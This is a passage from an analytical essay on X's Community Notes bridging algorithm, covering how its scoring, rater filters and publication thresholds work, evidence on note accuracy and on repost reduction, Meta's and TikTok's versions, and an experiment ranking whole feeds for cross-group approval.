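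Helpful votes from the other side raise a one-sided note's score. If one more rater at +0.5 calls the note helpful, that side's approval rises to one in three and the intercept to 0.47. That is above the 0.40 threshold, but the factor, at 0.67 in size, is still too large, so the note stays hidden. After three such votes, the intercept is 0.60, the factor is 0.40 in size, and the note appears.

"Approval across groups" here means a high average with a limited gap between the sides, so a note can pass without a majority on both. In the same simplified setting, a note that 90% of one side and 45% of the other found helpful would have an intercept of 0.475 and a factor of magnitude 0.45, and would pass.

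### What the penalties do

Regularisation pulls scores towards zero. With the rater factors held fixed and the 2022 penalties added, the balanced note's intercept falls only from 0.55 to 0.54, and the one-sided note's from 0.300 to 0.298. A note with fewer ratings loses more, because the penalty on each note stays the same while every rating adds evidence. Even a small drop can matter near the threshold, where the difference between 0.41 and 0.39 can decide whether millions of people see a note.

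The more important effect comes from penalising intercepts five times as heavily as factors. Suppose that all eight raters of a new note have a factor of −0.5, and six of them call it helpful. Nobody from the other side has rated the note, so we can't tell from the ratings whether it is good or merely suits that side. An intercept of 0.55 with a factor of 0 fits the ratings as well as an intercept of 0 with a factor of −1.1, and so do suitable mixtures of the two. The algorithm picks the solution with the smallest total penalty, which has an intercept of about 0.24 and a factor of about −0.61, so the note fails. If the two penalties were equal, it would pick an intercept of about 0.44 and a factor of about −0.22, and X would publish a note that had support from only one side.

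Wojcik and colleagues chose the unequal penalties so that the model would explain as much as it could by viewpoint before crediting a note with general helpfulness, because they considered publishing a bad note worse than missing a good one. The penalties also make the 0.5 limit on factors meaningful. Without them, doubling every rater's factor and halving every note's would leave the predictions unchanged, so a note factor could take any size.

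Because of this caution, a good note may stay hidden if the people most likely to disagree with it never rate it. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) fitted the model to 212.9 million public ratings and compared notes in different languages. Notes in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, against 37 for all notes, and X published 7.8% of them, against 10.9% overall. Adjusting for the number of ratings raised the Greek figure to 11.7%. Greek notes therefore lacked raters, and the formula itself did not seem to work against them.

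### The checks around the formula

The formula is only part of the system that decides which notes appear. Wojcik and colleagues dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, then ran the model twice. After the first run, they gave each note a provisional status and compared every rater's early votes with it. They counted only the first five votes on each note, and only those cast in its first 48 hours, so that raters couldn't earn credit by copying a published result.

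The second run excluded raters whose early votes matched the provisional status less than 66% of the time. It also excluded raters who had written notes if they had fewer than five provisionally helpful notes for every unhelpful one, or if their notes had an average intercept below 0.05. These filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. The second run used the remaining votes to set the final status.

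Filtering by agreement keeps out people who vote at random or only to obstruct, but it also removes some people for being in a minority. A contributor who notices an error that most raters miss will look unreliable until others notice it too, and some researchers argue that tying influence to agreement pushes raters towards the majority view. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that, after accounting for ideology, the model gives equal influence to all raters who pass the filter. They propose adding a quality score for each rater.

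X has added a good deal to the 2022 design. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, the current system requires a minimum surplus of "helpful" votes, filters notes by the tags that raters attach to explain their votes, and runs further models for particular topics and groups of contributors alongside the core one. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists three more safeguards: detecting cliques of accounts that rate together, predicting which notes are likely to lose their status, and holding provisionally helpful notes for a period to gather more ratings. A published note can still drop below the threshold as votes come in, and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) recalculates scores from X's public code to study such changes.

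These additions make it harder to predict by hand which notes will pass, but the intercept still largely determines the outcome. Andreou and Sirivianos checked an earlier version of their refit against X's decisions. When they compared a note X had published with one it had rated unhelpful, the published note had the higher intercept 99.3% of the time. This comparison was easier than the one X faces every day, since most notes are neither published nor rated unhelpful. Against all unpublished notes, the figure was 88%.

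Meta's *Community Notes* page describes a similar principle for Meta's apps. Meta uses only contributors' rating histories to infer which of them normally disagree, and it doesn't count a contributor's votes until they have rated ten notes.

### One line for every disagreement

The algorithm learns viewpoints only from ratings, so its line represents whatever disagreement best explains how contributors rate notes. In practice this disagreement is mostly political. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research in 13 countries that found the algorithm's positions aligned with an independent left-right scale. In their own refit, notes about immigration and elections had the largest factors on average, and notes about scams had some of the smallest. X published 27% of the scam notes and 7% of the immigration notes.

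Contributors are not a random sample of users, and they choose which notes to rate. In the 2022 pilot, most of them rated notes on posts they saw in their own feeds, so an author's followers were more likely than others to rate notes on that author's posts. A small minority of contributors submits most of the ratings, so they may strongly influence the division between raters that the model finds. If someone reads a note but doesn't rate it, the model ignores the missing rating.

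A single line also can't represent two kinds of disagreement that cut across each other. Suppose there are two conservatives, only one of whom trusts public health agencies. If both rate a note about vaccines helpful, people who often disagree have agreed on it. But if both have a factor of −0.4 in the model, their votes are treated as coming from the same side.

Wojcik and colleagues considered giving each rater a second viewpoint number. In their data it lowered the typical prediction error from 0.076 to 0.073, which they thought too small a gain to justify results that were harder to interpret and reproduce. They expected to add dimensions as the programme grew. They had 3,261 raters after filtering and the 2026 refit has 1.07 million, but X's core model still uses one viewpoint number per rater. X still gives the risk of overfitting as the reason.

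Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether that reason still holds. They fitted the model to the July 2026 data with different numbers of dimensions and measured the error on ratings they had held back.

| Viewpoint numbers for each rater and note | Typical error on held-back ratings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3771 |
| 1 | 0.3085 |
| 2 | 0.2899 |
| 3 | 0.2892 |

Adding a second number lowers the error by 6%, compared with 18% for the first, and a third hardly helps. The improvement from the second number is unlikely to be an accident of fitting, because it disappeared when Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the ratings at random. They also learned raters' positions from eight other topics and used them to predict votes on COVID and Ukraine notes. On those notes, the second number reduced the error more than the first did.

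They interpret the new axis as trust in institutions, such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it and notes about immigration lie near its centre. This interpretation is plausible but not established. They sorted notes into topics using mostly English keywords, which covered only 21% of the notes, and the axis that transferred between topics matched the trust axis only weakly.

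The effect of leaving out the trust axis is clearest in notes that hardly divide raters politically. Among such notes with at least 100 ratings, X published 71.5% of the fifth that divided raters least on the trust axis and 11.7% of the fifth that divided them most. Some notes in the second group may just be less helpful, so the gap does not show that X is wrongly suppressing them. They also have low intercepts in the two-dimensional model, so switching to it while keeping the present rule would not publish them. But the one-dimensional model loses the information that raters at one end of the trust axis find these notes useful, and instead represents them as having mild political leanings and little appeal.

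X's additional models may recover some of this, since a model for one topic could learn a different line from the general one. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted only the core model, so their results don't show how much. Each additional model still places each rater on a single line.

A note may go unpublished because it is poor, because one side never rated it, or because it divided people in a way the model doesn't represent. People may also disagree about a plain fact. After the June 2026 mayoral primary in Los Angeles, none of more than 50 notes on a false claim about the vote count gained cross-group approval, even though, according to *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, there was no shortage of ratings.

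If X added the trust axis to the publication rule, it would have to decide what counts as a bridge. If a note needed agreement along both axes, X would publish fewer notes. If agreement along either axis were enough, it would publish more, including some that divide raters by party but not by trust in institutions. X now publishes 0.45% of notes of this last kind.

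## Does cross-group approval select accurate and useful notes?

A bridging rule is worth having only if notes that both sides of a divide approve tend to be better than other notes. The argument for expecting them to be better is that partisanship can't easily explain approval from both sides, so the note's quality is the most likely explanation.

The evidence partly supports the claim that cross-group approval selects accurate and useful notes. Doctors judged nearly all of a sample of vaccine notes accurate, readers trust notes more than bare warning labels, and posts spread much less once a note appears. But X withholds many accurate notes, especially on politics, and the notes it publishes usually appear after most of the reposting is over.

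### Why an opponent's vote counts for more

Suppose a note criticises a Democratic politician. In this invented example, Republican raters call it helpful 90% of the time if it is good and 70% if it is poor, because they enjoy it either way. Democratic raters call it helpful 50% of the time if it is good and 10% if it is poor. As evidence that the note is good, a Republican's approval has a likelihood ratio of 90/70, or about 1.3, and a Democrat's has a ratio of 50/10, or 5. If the raters judge independently, the ratios multiply, so approval from one of each gives about 6.4, while approval from two Republicans gives about 1.7.

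The combined ratio depends heavily on raters making mistakes independently, but people who disagree about politics may still have read the same mistaken report. If one poor note in ten repeats an error that both parties believe, and everyone approves of those notes, the chance that both raters approve of a poor note rises from 7% to about 16%. The combined ratio then falls from 6.4 to about 2.8. Recruiting more raters wouldn't help, because they would share the error too.

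X may have weakened raters' independence. In September 2022 it began scoring contributors on whether their ratings matched each note's final status, and it lets people write notes only if their score is high enough. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) re-estimated raters' viewpoints week by week from X's public data. The share of raters on the smaller side of the divide fell from 41.6% before October 2022 to 36.2% afterwards, and those who stayed on that side moved towards the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated in both periods, the correlation between a rater's alignment with a note and the rating they gave fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial topics also drew relatively fewer notes.

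Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that raters in the minority had started to anticipate the majority's verdict. They may be right, but the company also launched the programme to the general public on 6 October 2022, within days of the date that separates their two periods. The launch changed which notes people wrote and who was watching, and following a fixed group of raters doesn't remove that effect. The correlation would also weaken if raters had learned to judge notes by their sources instead of their politics.

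### What raters reward

A note rated "helpful" isn't necessarily true. X asks contributors to favour notes that cite good sources, are easy to understand, address the post's claim, give important context and use neutral language. A false note that is clear and courteous could meet most of these criteria. In *The trust-consensus paradox*, a report from the extremism and disinformation researchers at ISD, de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) scored the 50 notes with the most "helpful" ratings against X's criteria. More than three-quarters were easy to understand, addressed the claim and gave important context, but only 64% cited a broad range of reliable sources. They also found dozens of references to Kremlin-affiliated websites in other notes rated helpful.

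Still, raters do notice sources. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research in which a link to an outside source multiplied the odds of a helpful verdict by 2.33, while links to strongly biased outlets on either side made that verdict less likely. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 5% of English-language notes link to professional fact-checkers. The share is 7% among notes rated helpful and 1% among those rated unhelpful.

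They also compared 20,000 heavily rated notes, half with a fact-checking link and half without. The notes with links got higher ratings on average. Raters were more likely to tick "good sources" for them, but also more likely to tick "sources missing or unreliable". One would expect this split if some raters distrust fact-checkers in general, and it fits Andreou and Sirivianos's axis of trust in institutions.

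### How accurate the notes are

*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports the most direct check on accuracy, in which medical professionals judged 98% of 205 COVID-19 notes accurate. The result is impressive, though the medical evidence behind many of the claims on this subject is well documented. It also doesn't show how much of the accuracy is due to bridging, because that would require the same professionals to judge notes that failed to win approval. If 90% of those were accurate too, the filter would be adding little accuracy.

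Other research suggests that crowds can judge news well. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2021 experiment in which a small, politically balanced group of laypeople matched professional fact-checkers on contested political stories. Community Notes contributors, however, rate helpfulness rather than accuracy and choose what to rate. Another study they cite found that crowds' credibility ratings agree more closely with those of journalism experts than with those of scientists, so the result may not extend to technical subjects.

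Some of the notes' accuracy also comes from professional fact-checkers. The Spanish fact-checking site Maldita analysed nearly 1.2 million notes written in 2024 and, according to Poynter (2025), found that fact-checkers were among the three most cited sources, along with Wikipedia and other posts on X. Notes that cited fact-checkers also appeared faster. If platforms stop paying fact-checkers because they think volunteers can do the job, the volunteers will have fewer fact-checks to cite.

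In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated the filter's errors by simulating notes with known helpfulness and slant, and honest raters with known leniency and viewpoint. They ran X's open-source code on the simulated votes and compared its decisions with those it would have made from the true values. In a small test where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the code missed 1.3% of the notes it should have published, and 7% of those it published shouldn't have passed. With 20,000 notes and ratings as sparse as X's, it missed more than 40% of the notes it should have published in every condition they tried, and over 80% when raters differed widely in leniency. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those published shouldn't have passed.

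That last figure doesn't contradict the doctors' 98%, because the two measure different things. In the simulation, a note counts as wrongly passed if its true helpfulness is 0.39 when the threshold is 0.40, or if it is slightly too one-sided. The simulated notes make no claims that could be true or false. The more robust finding is that sparse ratings lead the algorithm to miss many good notes even when nobody is cheating.

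### How much X withholds

Truong and colleagues report that X published 8.3% of the notes that contributors submitted between January 2021 and January 2025. The share peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and had fallen to 8.2% by May 2025. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported in September 2025 that X had published 8.7% of the 325,000 notes proposed over the previous six months. Andreou and Sirivianos's refit of data to June 2026 gives a higher share, 10.9%, but this doesn't indicate a recovery, because they left out notes with fewer than five ratings.

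Most notes don't get enough agreement among raters to be classed as helpful or unhelpful. Borenstein and colleagues report that of the 1.5 million notes written by early January 2025, raters had found 135,000 helpful and 51,000 unhelpful, leaving 1.3 million undecided.

Many notes don't deserve to appear, so a low publication rate isn't a fault in itself. Borenstein and colleagues set aside 268,000 English notes on posts that contributors had classed as not misleading. On the day of the 2024 US election, Poynter (2024) collected 849 notes on 166 popular election tweets and judged that only 55 of the tweets contained a checkable claim. X had published 24 of the notes.

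The variation between topics is harder to excuse. The table shows Andreou and Sirivianos's estimates, and its middle column shows how strongly notes on each topic divided raters politically.

| Topic | Average political factor (size) | Share published |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 0.27 | 27.2% |
| Crypto | 0.25 | 22.2% |
| AI and technology | 0.28 | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.31 | 12.6% |
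| Guns | 0.43 | 11.3% |
| COVID and vaccines | 0.44 | 9.0% |
| Climate | 0.48 | 8.7% |
| Elections | 0.50 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 0.53 | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 0.40 | 6.3% |

Notes about scams are four times as likely to be published as notes about Gaza. The more plausible explanation is that nobody has a political motive to defend a scammer, though the scam notes could also be that much better. De la Fuente and colleagues examined the 25 most-voted election notes of 2024. They considered 11 accurate, necessary and within X's standards, and X had published two. The notes it withheld included corrections of claims that the 2020 election was stolen. The campaign group CCDH (2024) reported that X was not showing users 74% of the accurate notes in the group's sample. Both figures depend on how each organisation chose its notes and judged their accuracy, but they show an error in the same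 direction as the simulation.

Withholding notes also affects which falsehoods get corrected. About half of the roughly 27,000 published notes that ISD sorted by topic concerned soft news, such as entertainment. Notes about conspiracy theories mostly addressed fringe beliefs, such as a flat earth or a faked moon landing. The Great Replacement theory, which holds that elites are deliberately replacing white populations, was less likely to receive a published note.

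A true note can also fall below the approval threshold after passing it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* found that ratings polarise once X displays a note, and that some notes lose their status because of negative votes from a small group of raters whose views differ from those of the earlier supporters. When the researchers reran the algorithm without those raters, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose substantially. They attribute the late votes to ideology. But removing opponents' votes from a bridging system will nearly always raise a note's score, so the rerun shows that these raters brought the notes down, but not that their ratings were wrong.

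### Trust in notes and in plain flags

Before community notes, platforms often marked a false post with a short label such as "Checked by fact-checkers". Borenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Drolsbach and others (2024) that compared such labels with community notes. People trusted the notes more, whatever their politics, and the notes helped them spot misleading posts more accurately. The extra trust seems to have come mainly from the context in the notes, as de la Fuente and colleagues point out.

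This is good evidence that explanations work better than bare labels, but weaker evidence for bridging, since a professional fact-checker might have earned the same trust with the same two sentences and link. *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths* (Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 21 studies, concludes that professionals are generally more trusted. The comparison is rough, because the reviewers rated each study low, moderate or high by discussion, and 13 of the 21 concerned Community Notes or its pilot. One of the studies that directly compared professional and community fact-checking found no significant difference in how much they reduced misinformation.

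A note also suits Klenk's idea of revealing reasons better than a flag does. A flag gives only a verdict, which is no help to readers who don't trust the people behind it. If a note dates a photograph to 2019 and links to the original, a sceptic can check the claim.

### Is silence better than a disputed note?

Fact-checkers' main complaint is that agreement has nothing to do with truth. Mündges (2026), in *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation*, argues on behalf of a European network of fact-checkers that requiring cross-group approval lets "partisans hold facts hostage", since valid information fails to win approval whenever it helps one side too much. He wants platforms to publish certified fact-checkers' notes without waiting for a vote, and to let fact-checkers verify volunteers' notes on urgent subjects. His members would be paid for this work, but the validity of the complaint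 doesn't depend on that.

The programme's defence is that a note half the public rejects may do more harm than no note. X described Community Notes in 2023 as "designed to be helpful and informative to people across viewpoints", and the engineers of the first version preferred missing good notes to publishing bad ones. A disputed note would probably change few minds on the side it offends. It could also make the label look partisan, so that the same readers would later dismiss a note about a scam. De la Fuente and colleagues criticise the programme but accept part of this argument. They call it a paradox that the system might lose its broad trust if its notes appeared more often on controversial posts.

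Withholding disputed notes may also make false posts more believable, though. In a 2020 experiment by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, which Andreou and Sirivianos cite, putting warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked false ones look more accurate. If readers of X come to expect notes on false posts, an unmarked claim about a stolen election gains a little credibility because scams carry notes. The defence of withholding disputed notes therefore holds only if showing them would reduce trust enough to outweigh this effect. A platform could test this by showing a random group of users the notes that narrowly missed the threshold, then measuring beliefs and trust on each side. Until someone publishes such a test, the preference for withholding these notes is a reasonable guess.

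The case for withholding a note applies when many people have seen and rejected it, but not when too few people have rated it, as with a large part of the backlog. A fast lane for fact-checkers would be least risky for notes with too few ratings, because it would make up for missing votes instead of overruling votes already cast.

### What notes do to the spread of a post

In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) collected minute-by-minute repost counts for 237,677 English-language posts on which contributors had written notes between October 2022 and June 2024. Only about a tenth of the notes ever appeared, so the researchers could pair each post whose note appeared with a similar post whose note didn't, matching on features such as the author's following, the topic and the tone. They then compared how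 reposts changed in the two groups from a few hours before the note appeared to twelve hours after.

*Nature Communications* published the study in May 2026, with slightly revised figures. According to the University of Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media*, it covers 237,180 posts and found that notes reduced later reposts by an average of 61.2% and made authors 94.3% more likely to delete their posts. In a different study, described in the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*, posts with public notes were 32% more likely to be deleted.

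Matching can't rule out that the posts whose notes won approval were more obviously false and would have lost momentum anyway, but this is less of a worry because reposts in the two groups followed similar paths before the notes appeared. In the 2024 version, the effect also grew from 38.6% in the first hour to 68.2% by the twelfth. Notes reduced later reposts by 68% when they appeared four to eight hours after the post, and by 46% when they took 20 to 24 hours.

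Most notes arrive later than that first window. In the 2024 version, the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, while posts that received notes got half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours on average. A separate analysis with a different method found that notes reduced reposts by 45.7% after they appeared but by only 11.4% over a post's whole life. The ratio of these figures implies that roughly three-quarters of the reposting had happened before the note appeared. Views fell by 14% after the note and by 5.7% overall.

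Delays are worse when news moves quickly. De la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, which together had more than 111 million views. Only 10% had a visible note, and the median wait was 46 hours. Half of the others had a proposed note that hadn't gathered enough votes.

X has tried to shorten the delay and to reach people who saw a post before its note appeared. In November 2025 it announced a pilot of a new scoring method, which *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) describes as a response to criticism that notes are slow. X already notifies people who liked, reposted or replied to a post once its note has been up for 24 hours. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026), Musk said in July 2026 that these people would get a direct message instead, but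 this would still not reach people who only read the post.

These figures don't measure whether the notes are accurate. A false note with a confident tone and an official-looking box might also reduce reposts. In Klenk's terms, a fall in reposts shows that notes influence people effectively, but he would want to know whether people hold back because they have seen a reason to. Some may do so only to avoid embarrassment.

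### Meta, TikTok and YouTube

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its US fact-checking programme and adopt community notes, using X's open-source algorithm, on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In September 2025 Indicator reported the company's first figures. About 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 notes in six months, and Meta had published about 6% of them, or 900. Mündges contrasts this with the fact-checking labels that Meta put on around 35 million Facebook posts in the European Union over a similar period. Counts of notes and labelled posts aren't directly comparable, because one fact-check can lead to labels on many copies of the same claim.

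The programme has since grown. In September 2026, when Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, it reported more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 published notes, and said that more than 200 million people in the US had seen a note in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that this is 0.036 published notes per contributor and asks whether volunteers will persist if their notes never appear. The ratio is hard to interpret because many contributors may have joined only to rate notes. Coverage is more informative, and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

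AFP's *Meta teste les notes des internautes en Amérique latine* (2026) reports Meta's defence that notes now outnumber the independent fact-checkers' output and often appear sooner. AFP, which Meta pays for fact-checks, quotes its own news director replying that the quality of notes matters, not their quantity.

Outsiders got their first good look at the quality of Meta's Community Notes during the US midterms of November 2026. For *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes published in the month before the vote, using a data feed behind Meta's public dashboard. He had a language model sort them by subject, checked 5% by hand, and agreed with the model on 90% of those. About a quarter of the notes (1,669) concerned US politics. Some of these corrected politicians, whom Meta used to forbid its fact-checkers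 from flagging. Many others weren't fact-checks and offered unnecessary context or opinions. Selecting for cross-group approval allows this, because people on both sides can like a note that corrects nothing.

Meta's notes also have less effect than its fact-checks did. Meta told its Oversight Board, the quasi-independent body that reviews its content decisions, that a note doesn't affect a post's distribution or the money it earns. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) reports the Board's concern that in some countries contributors may divide over a football player or a taste in memes more than over politics. The algorithm would then publish notes that both sets of fans liked. Their agreement on a political claim would not be evidence of a note's quality, because their differences over football would give them no reason to disagree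 about the claim.

TikTok and YouTube have disclosed less. TikTok's version, Footnotes, had 80,000 contributors by July 2025 and supplements the company's fact-checking. YouTube began a pilot in June 2024. Outsiders can't tell how accurate the notes on either platform are, because neither publishes data like X's. Meta's dashboard links to only about 40 notes from the past day, although the Board says Meta promised data "on par" with X's.

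### Notes against the four tests

Notes do better than clicks on the evidence test, because judging whether a note would help readers understand a post is closer to weighing reasons than clicking is. However, a published note is much stronger evidence than a missing one. By CCDH's figure, X publishes 26% of accurate notes. If it also publishes 3% of inaccurate ones, and a proposed note has an even chance of being accurate, that chance rises to about 90% when X publishes the note but falls only to about 43% when X withholds it. Readers therefore have good grounds to trust a note they see, but almost no grounds to conclude that a post without one is sound.

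The selection of notes is partly sensitive to accuracy, because a note's sources affect how people rate it and later votes can remove a note that turns out to be wrong. But suppose two notes correct equally false vote counts and cite equally good sources. If one is about a scam poll that nobody defends and the other is about an election that half the raters think was stolen, X would probably publish only the first.

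X arguably passes the concern test. Its core formula for publishing notes doesn't use predicted clicks or visits, and the company has kept the programme even though a note sharply reduces a post's later reposts. X gives up little, since so few posts ever get a note, and it hasn't published how notes affect overall use. Meta's notes provide no such evidence, because a post with a note keeps spreading and earning money as before.

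Resilience is the most doubtful of the four. X built its safeguards for human volunteers acting mostly in good faith, but the safeguards now also have to handle organised down-voting and AI-written notes.

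## What happens when a whole feed is ranked for bridging?

Community Notes applies a bridging rule only to notes, but Ovadya wanted platforms to use one to rank whole feeds. In October 2023 he and Thorburn wrote in Nieman Lab that Facebook and X had already used the core logic of bridging, "albeit not in the main feed". The best evidence on main feeds therefore comes from researchers who altered people's feeds from outside the platforms. In the largest of these experiments, participants became slightly less polarised and reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

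### Why a feed is harder than a set of notes

Contributors to Community Notes all answer the same question, whether a note is helpful. Wojcik and colleagues could therefore check their algorithm by surveying users of different political affiliations, who found the notes it selected more helpful than those a non-bridging rule selected. Feed users don't answer a shared question about each post. A like can mean agreement, sympathy, amusement or a greeting to a friend, so Democrats and Republicans may like the same post for unrelated reasons. A lack of response is even harder to interpret, because most people who dislike a post just scroll past it, whereas the Community Notes model learns who disagrees with whom partly from "not helpful" votes.

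Many posts also never reach both sides. Left-leaning participants in the Twitter audit, for example, had few right-leaning tweets in their chronological timelines. If almost no liberals see a post, the platform has little data on whether they would approve of it. It could show the post to some of them to find out, but it would have no evidence that they want to see it. A feed also has to rank new posts before anyone has reacted to them.

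Finally, posts compete for space. A note appears if its score passes a threshold, so a good note about a scam doesn't push out a note about an election. In a feed, a post about gun control competes with a cake recipe. *Bridging Systems* (2023), Ovadya and Thorburn's longer account of the idea, illustrates bridging with a small feed in which the post that both parties like comes first and the most divisive post comes last. Comments under a single post are easier to rank because they share a subject and a readership, and a leaked document shows that Meta has used approval across groups as a signal for ranking them.

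The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes a laboratory test that avoided most of these problems. Jason Burton and colleagues asked 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, to upvote, downvote or ignore 72 short argumentative posts on six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on those topics before and after reading feeds of three posts. Depending on their group, they saw random posts, the posts with the most engagement, posts their own side had approved, posts both sides had approved, or the posts most likely to make the group's beliefs accurate.

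The bridging feed brought liberals and conservatives closer together "in some cases". The feed built for accuracy improved factual judgments, so a platform that wants accurate beliefs may need to rank for accuracy separately. Posts that a reader's own side had approved produced the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, yet readers rated them as more insightful. Real approval from both sides can therefore be a useful signal when people from both sides have voted on every post. Platforms rarely have such complete votes, and a real feed contains many more than three posts.

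### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five ways of ranking real feeds during the 2024 US presidential election. When a participant opened Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer, the researchers' browser extension intercepted the feed and sent the first 50 or so posts to their server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the participant saw them. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so the delay was the same for everyone.

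The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025. More than 250,000 people started the recruitment survey and about 17,000 installed the extension. The final sample was the 9,386 people who completed at least one survey and kept the extension for at least a week. Stray and colleagues chose three of the rankers through a competition judged by academics, and added two that use text classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund the study.

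- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that the classifiers scored highly for compassion, curiosity, respect, reasoning, personal stories and shared interests.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same, and moved down insults, threats, fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the posts with surprising ones, such as a well-known liberal expressing scepticism about immigration.
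- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political or social issues with posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- Add News inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, matched to what the participant usually saw, up to 15% of the feed.

None of the five counted actual approval from both sides. Diverse Approval predicted it, and the two Jigsaw rankers judged the wording of posts.

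### Less polarised, but less happy with the platforms

Stray and colleagues pooled the five rankers, as they had committed to do in advance, and found that the rankers reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations (SD) compared with the control group. The index combines feelings towards voters of each party, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. The average gap in warmth was about 40 points, and the rankers narrowed it by 1.5. Affective polarisation in the US has grown by about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades, so the change equals about two and a half years of growth.

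The 1.5-point figure falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level, which only the combined index reaches. Participants felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, but neither change was significant by itself. The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

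The experience index fell by 0.038 SD. It is based on questions about whether, in the past two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world. This result is statistically stronger than the polarisation result because the estimate is about three times its standard error, compared with just over two times for polarisation.

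The table gives each ranker's effects compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that pass the 5% threshold.

| Ranker | Polarisation (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | X (minutes a day) | Facebook (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* | −0.37* | −0.22* |
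| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* | −0.46* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 | −0.38* | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* | −0.37* | −0.20* |

The Add News and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic arms reduced polarisation by almost the same amount, but only Add News made people's reported experience significantly worse. Stray and colleagues suggest that upsetting news may be one reason. Another may be that Add News and Challenging Stereotypes added posts from accounts that participants didn't follow, perhaps at the expense of posts they cared about. That can't be the whole explanation, because Diverse Approval also added posts from accounts they didn't follow, and the experience index hardly changed.

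Challenging Stereotypes shows how far behaviour and reports can diverge. Participants in that arm clicked, liked and shared about 39% more on X than average, and spent more time there, while their reported experience fell. A company that judged the ranker by engagement on X would have called it a success. (The experience index covers all three platforms, so the people who clicked more on X may not be the ones who had a worse time.)

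A lower experience score doesn't necessarily mean that the feed was less worth reading. Someone who reads more about an election may see more that upsets them and more that they consider bad for the world, and still think the time was well spent. The other half of the index, on connection and learning, is closer to what a user would want from a feed, but a fall in the total could come from either half.

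### How much weight the results can bear

The figures for time on the platforms are labelled "all five", but they match, to within 0.001 of a minute, the figures that Stray and colleagues give for the two Jigsaw rankers alone. A simple average of the five arms would put the increase on X at about 0.13 minutes a day instead of 0.32. This is probably because of the statistical model, which compares people on the same date who are also the same number of days into the experiment. The other three rankers started about a month after the Jigsaw ones, so few members of the control group could be matched with their users. The survey results don't have this problem.

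Only some rankers increased time spent on X. One of them, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", raised it by about 16% by reordering posts, which counts against the assumption that platforms have already found the feed that keeps people longest. But that ranker left total time across the three platforms roughly unchanged, because people spent less time on Facebook and Reddit.

The extension worked only on computers, but people mostly use social media on phones. It recorded participants using the three sites for an average of about eight and a half minutes a day, so the rankers changed a small part of what they read. Stray and colleagues think the measured effect on polarisation is therefore an underestimate. They also expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, because users would pass on less hostile content and creators would adapt to the new incentives. Both changes in behaviour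 are plausible, but an experiment on scattered individuals can't test for them.

Only 3,739 participants completed the final survey in January 2025. People in the five treatment arms were no more likely to drop out than the control group, which removes the most obvious source of bias. But 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Polarisation fell by similar amounts among Democrats and everyone else, while reported experience fell by about 0.05 SD among Democrats and 0.015 SD among the rest. A sample that matched the country might have shown a smaller drop in reported experience.

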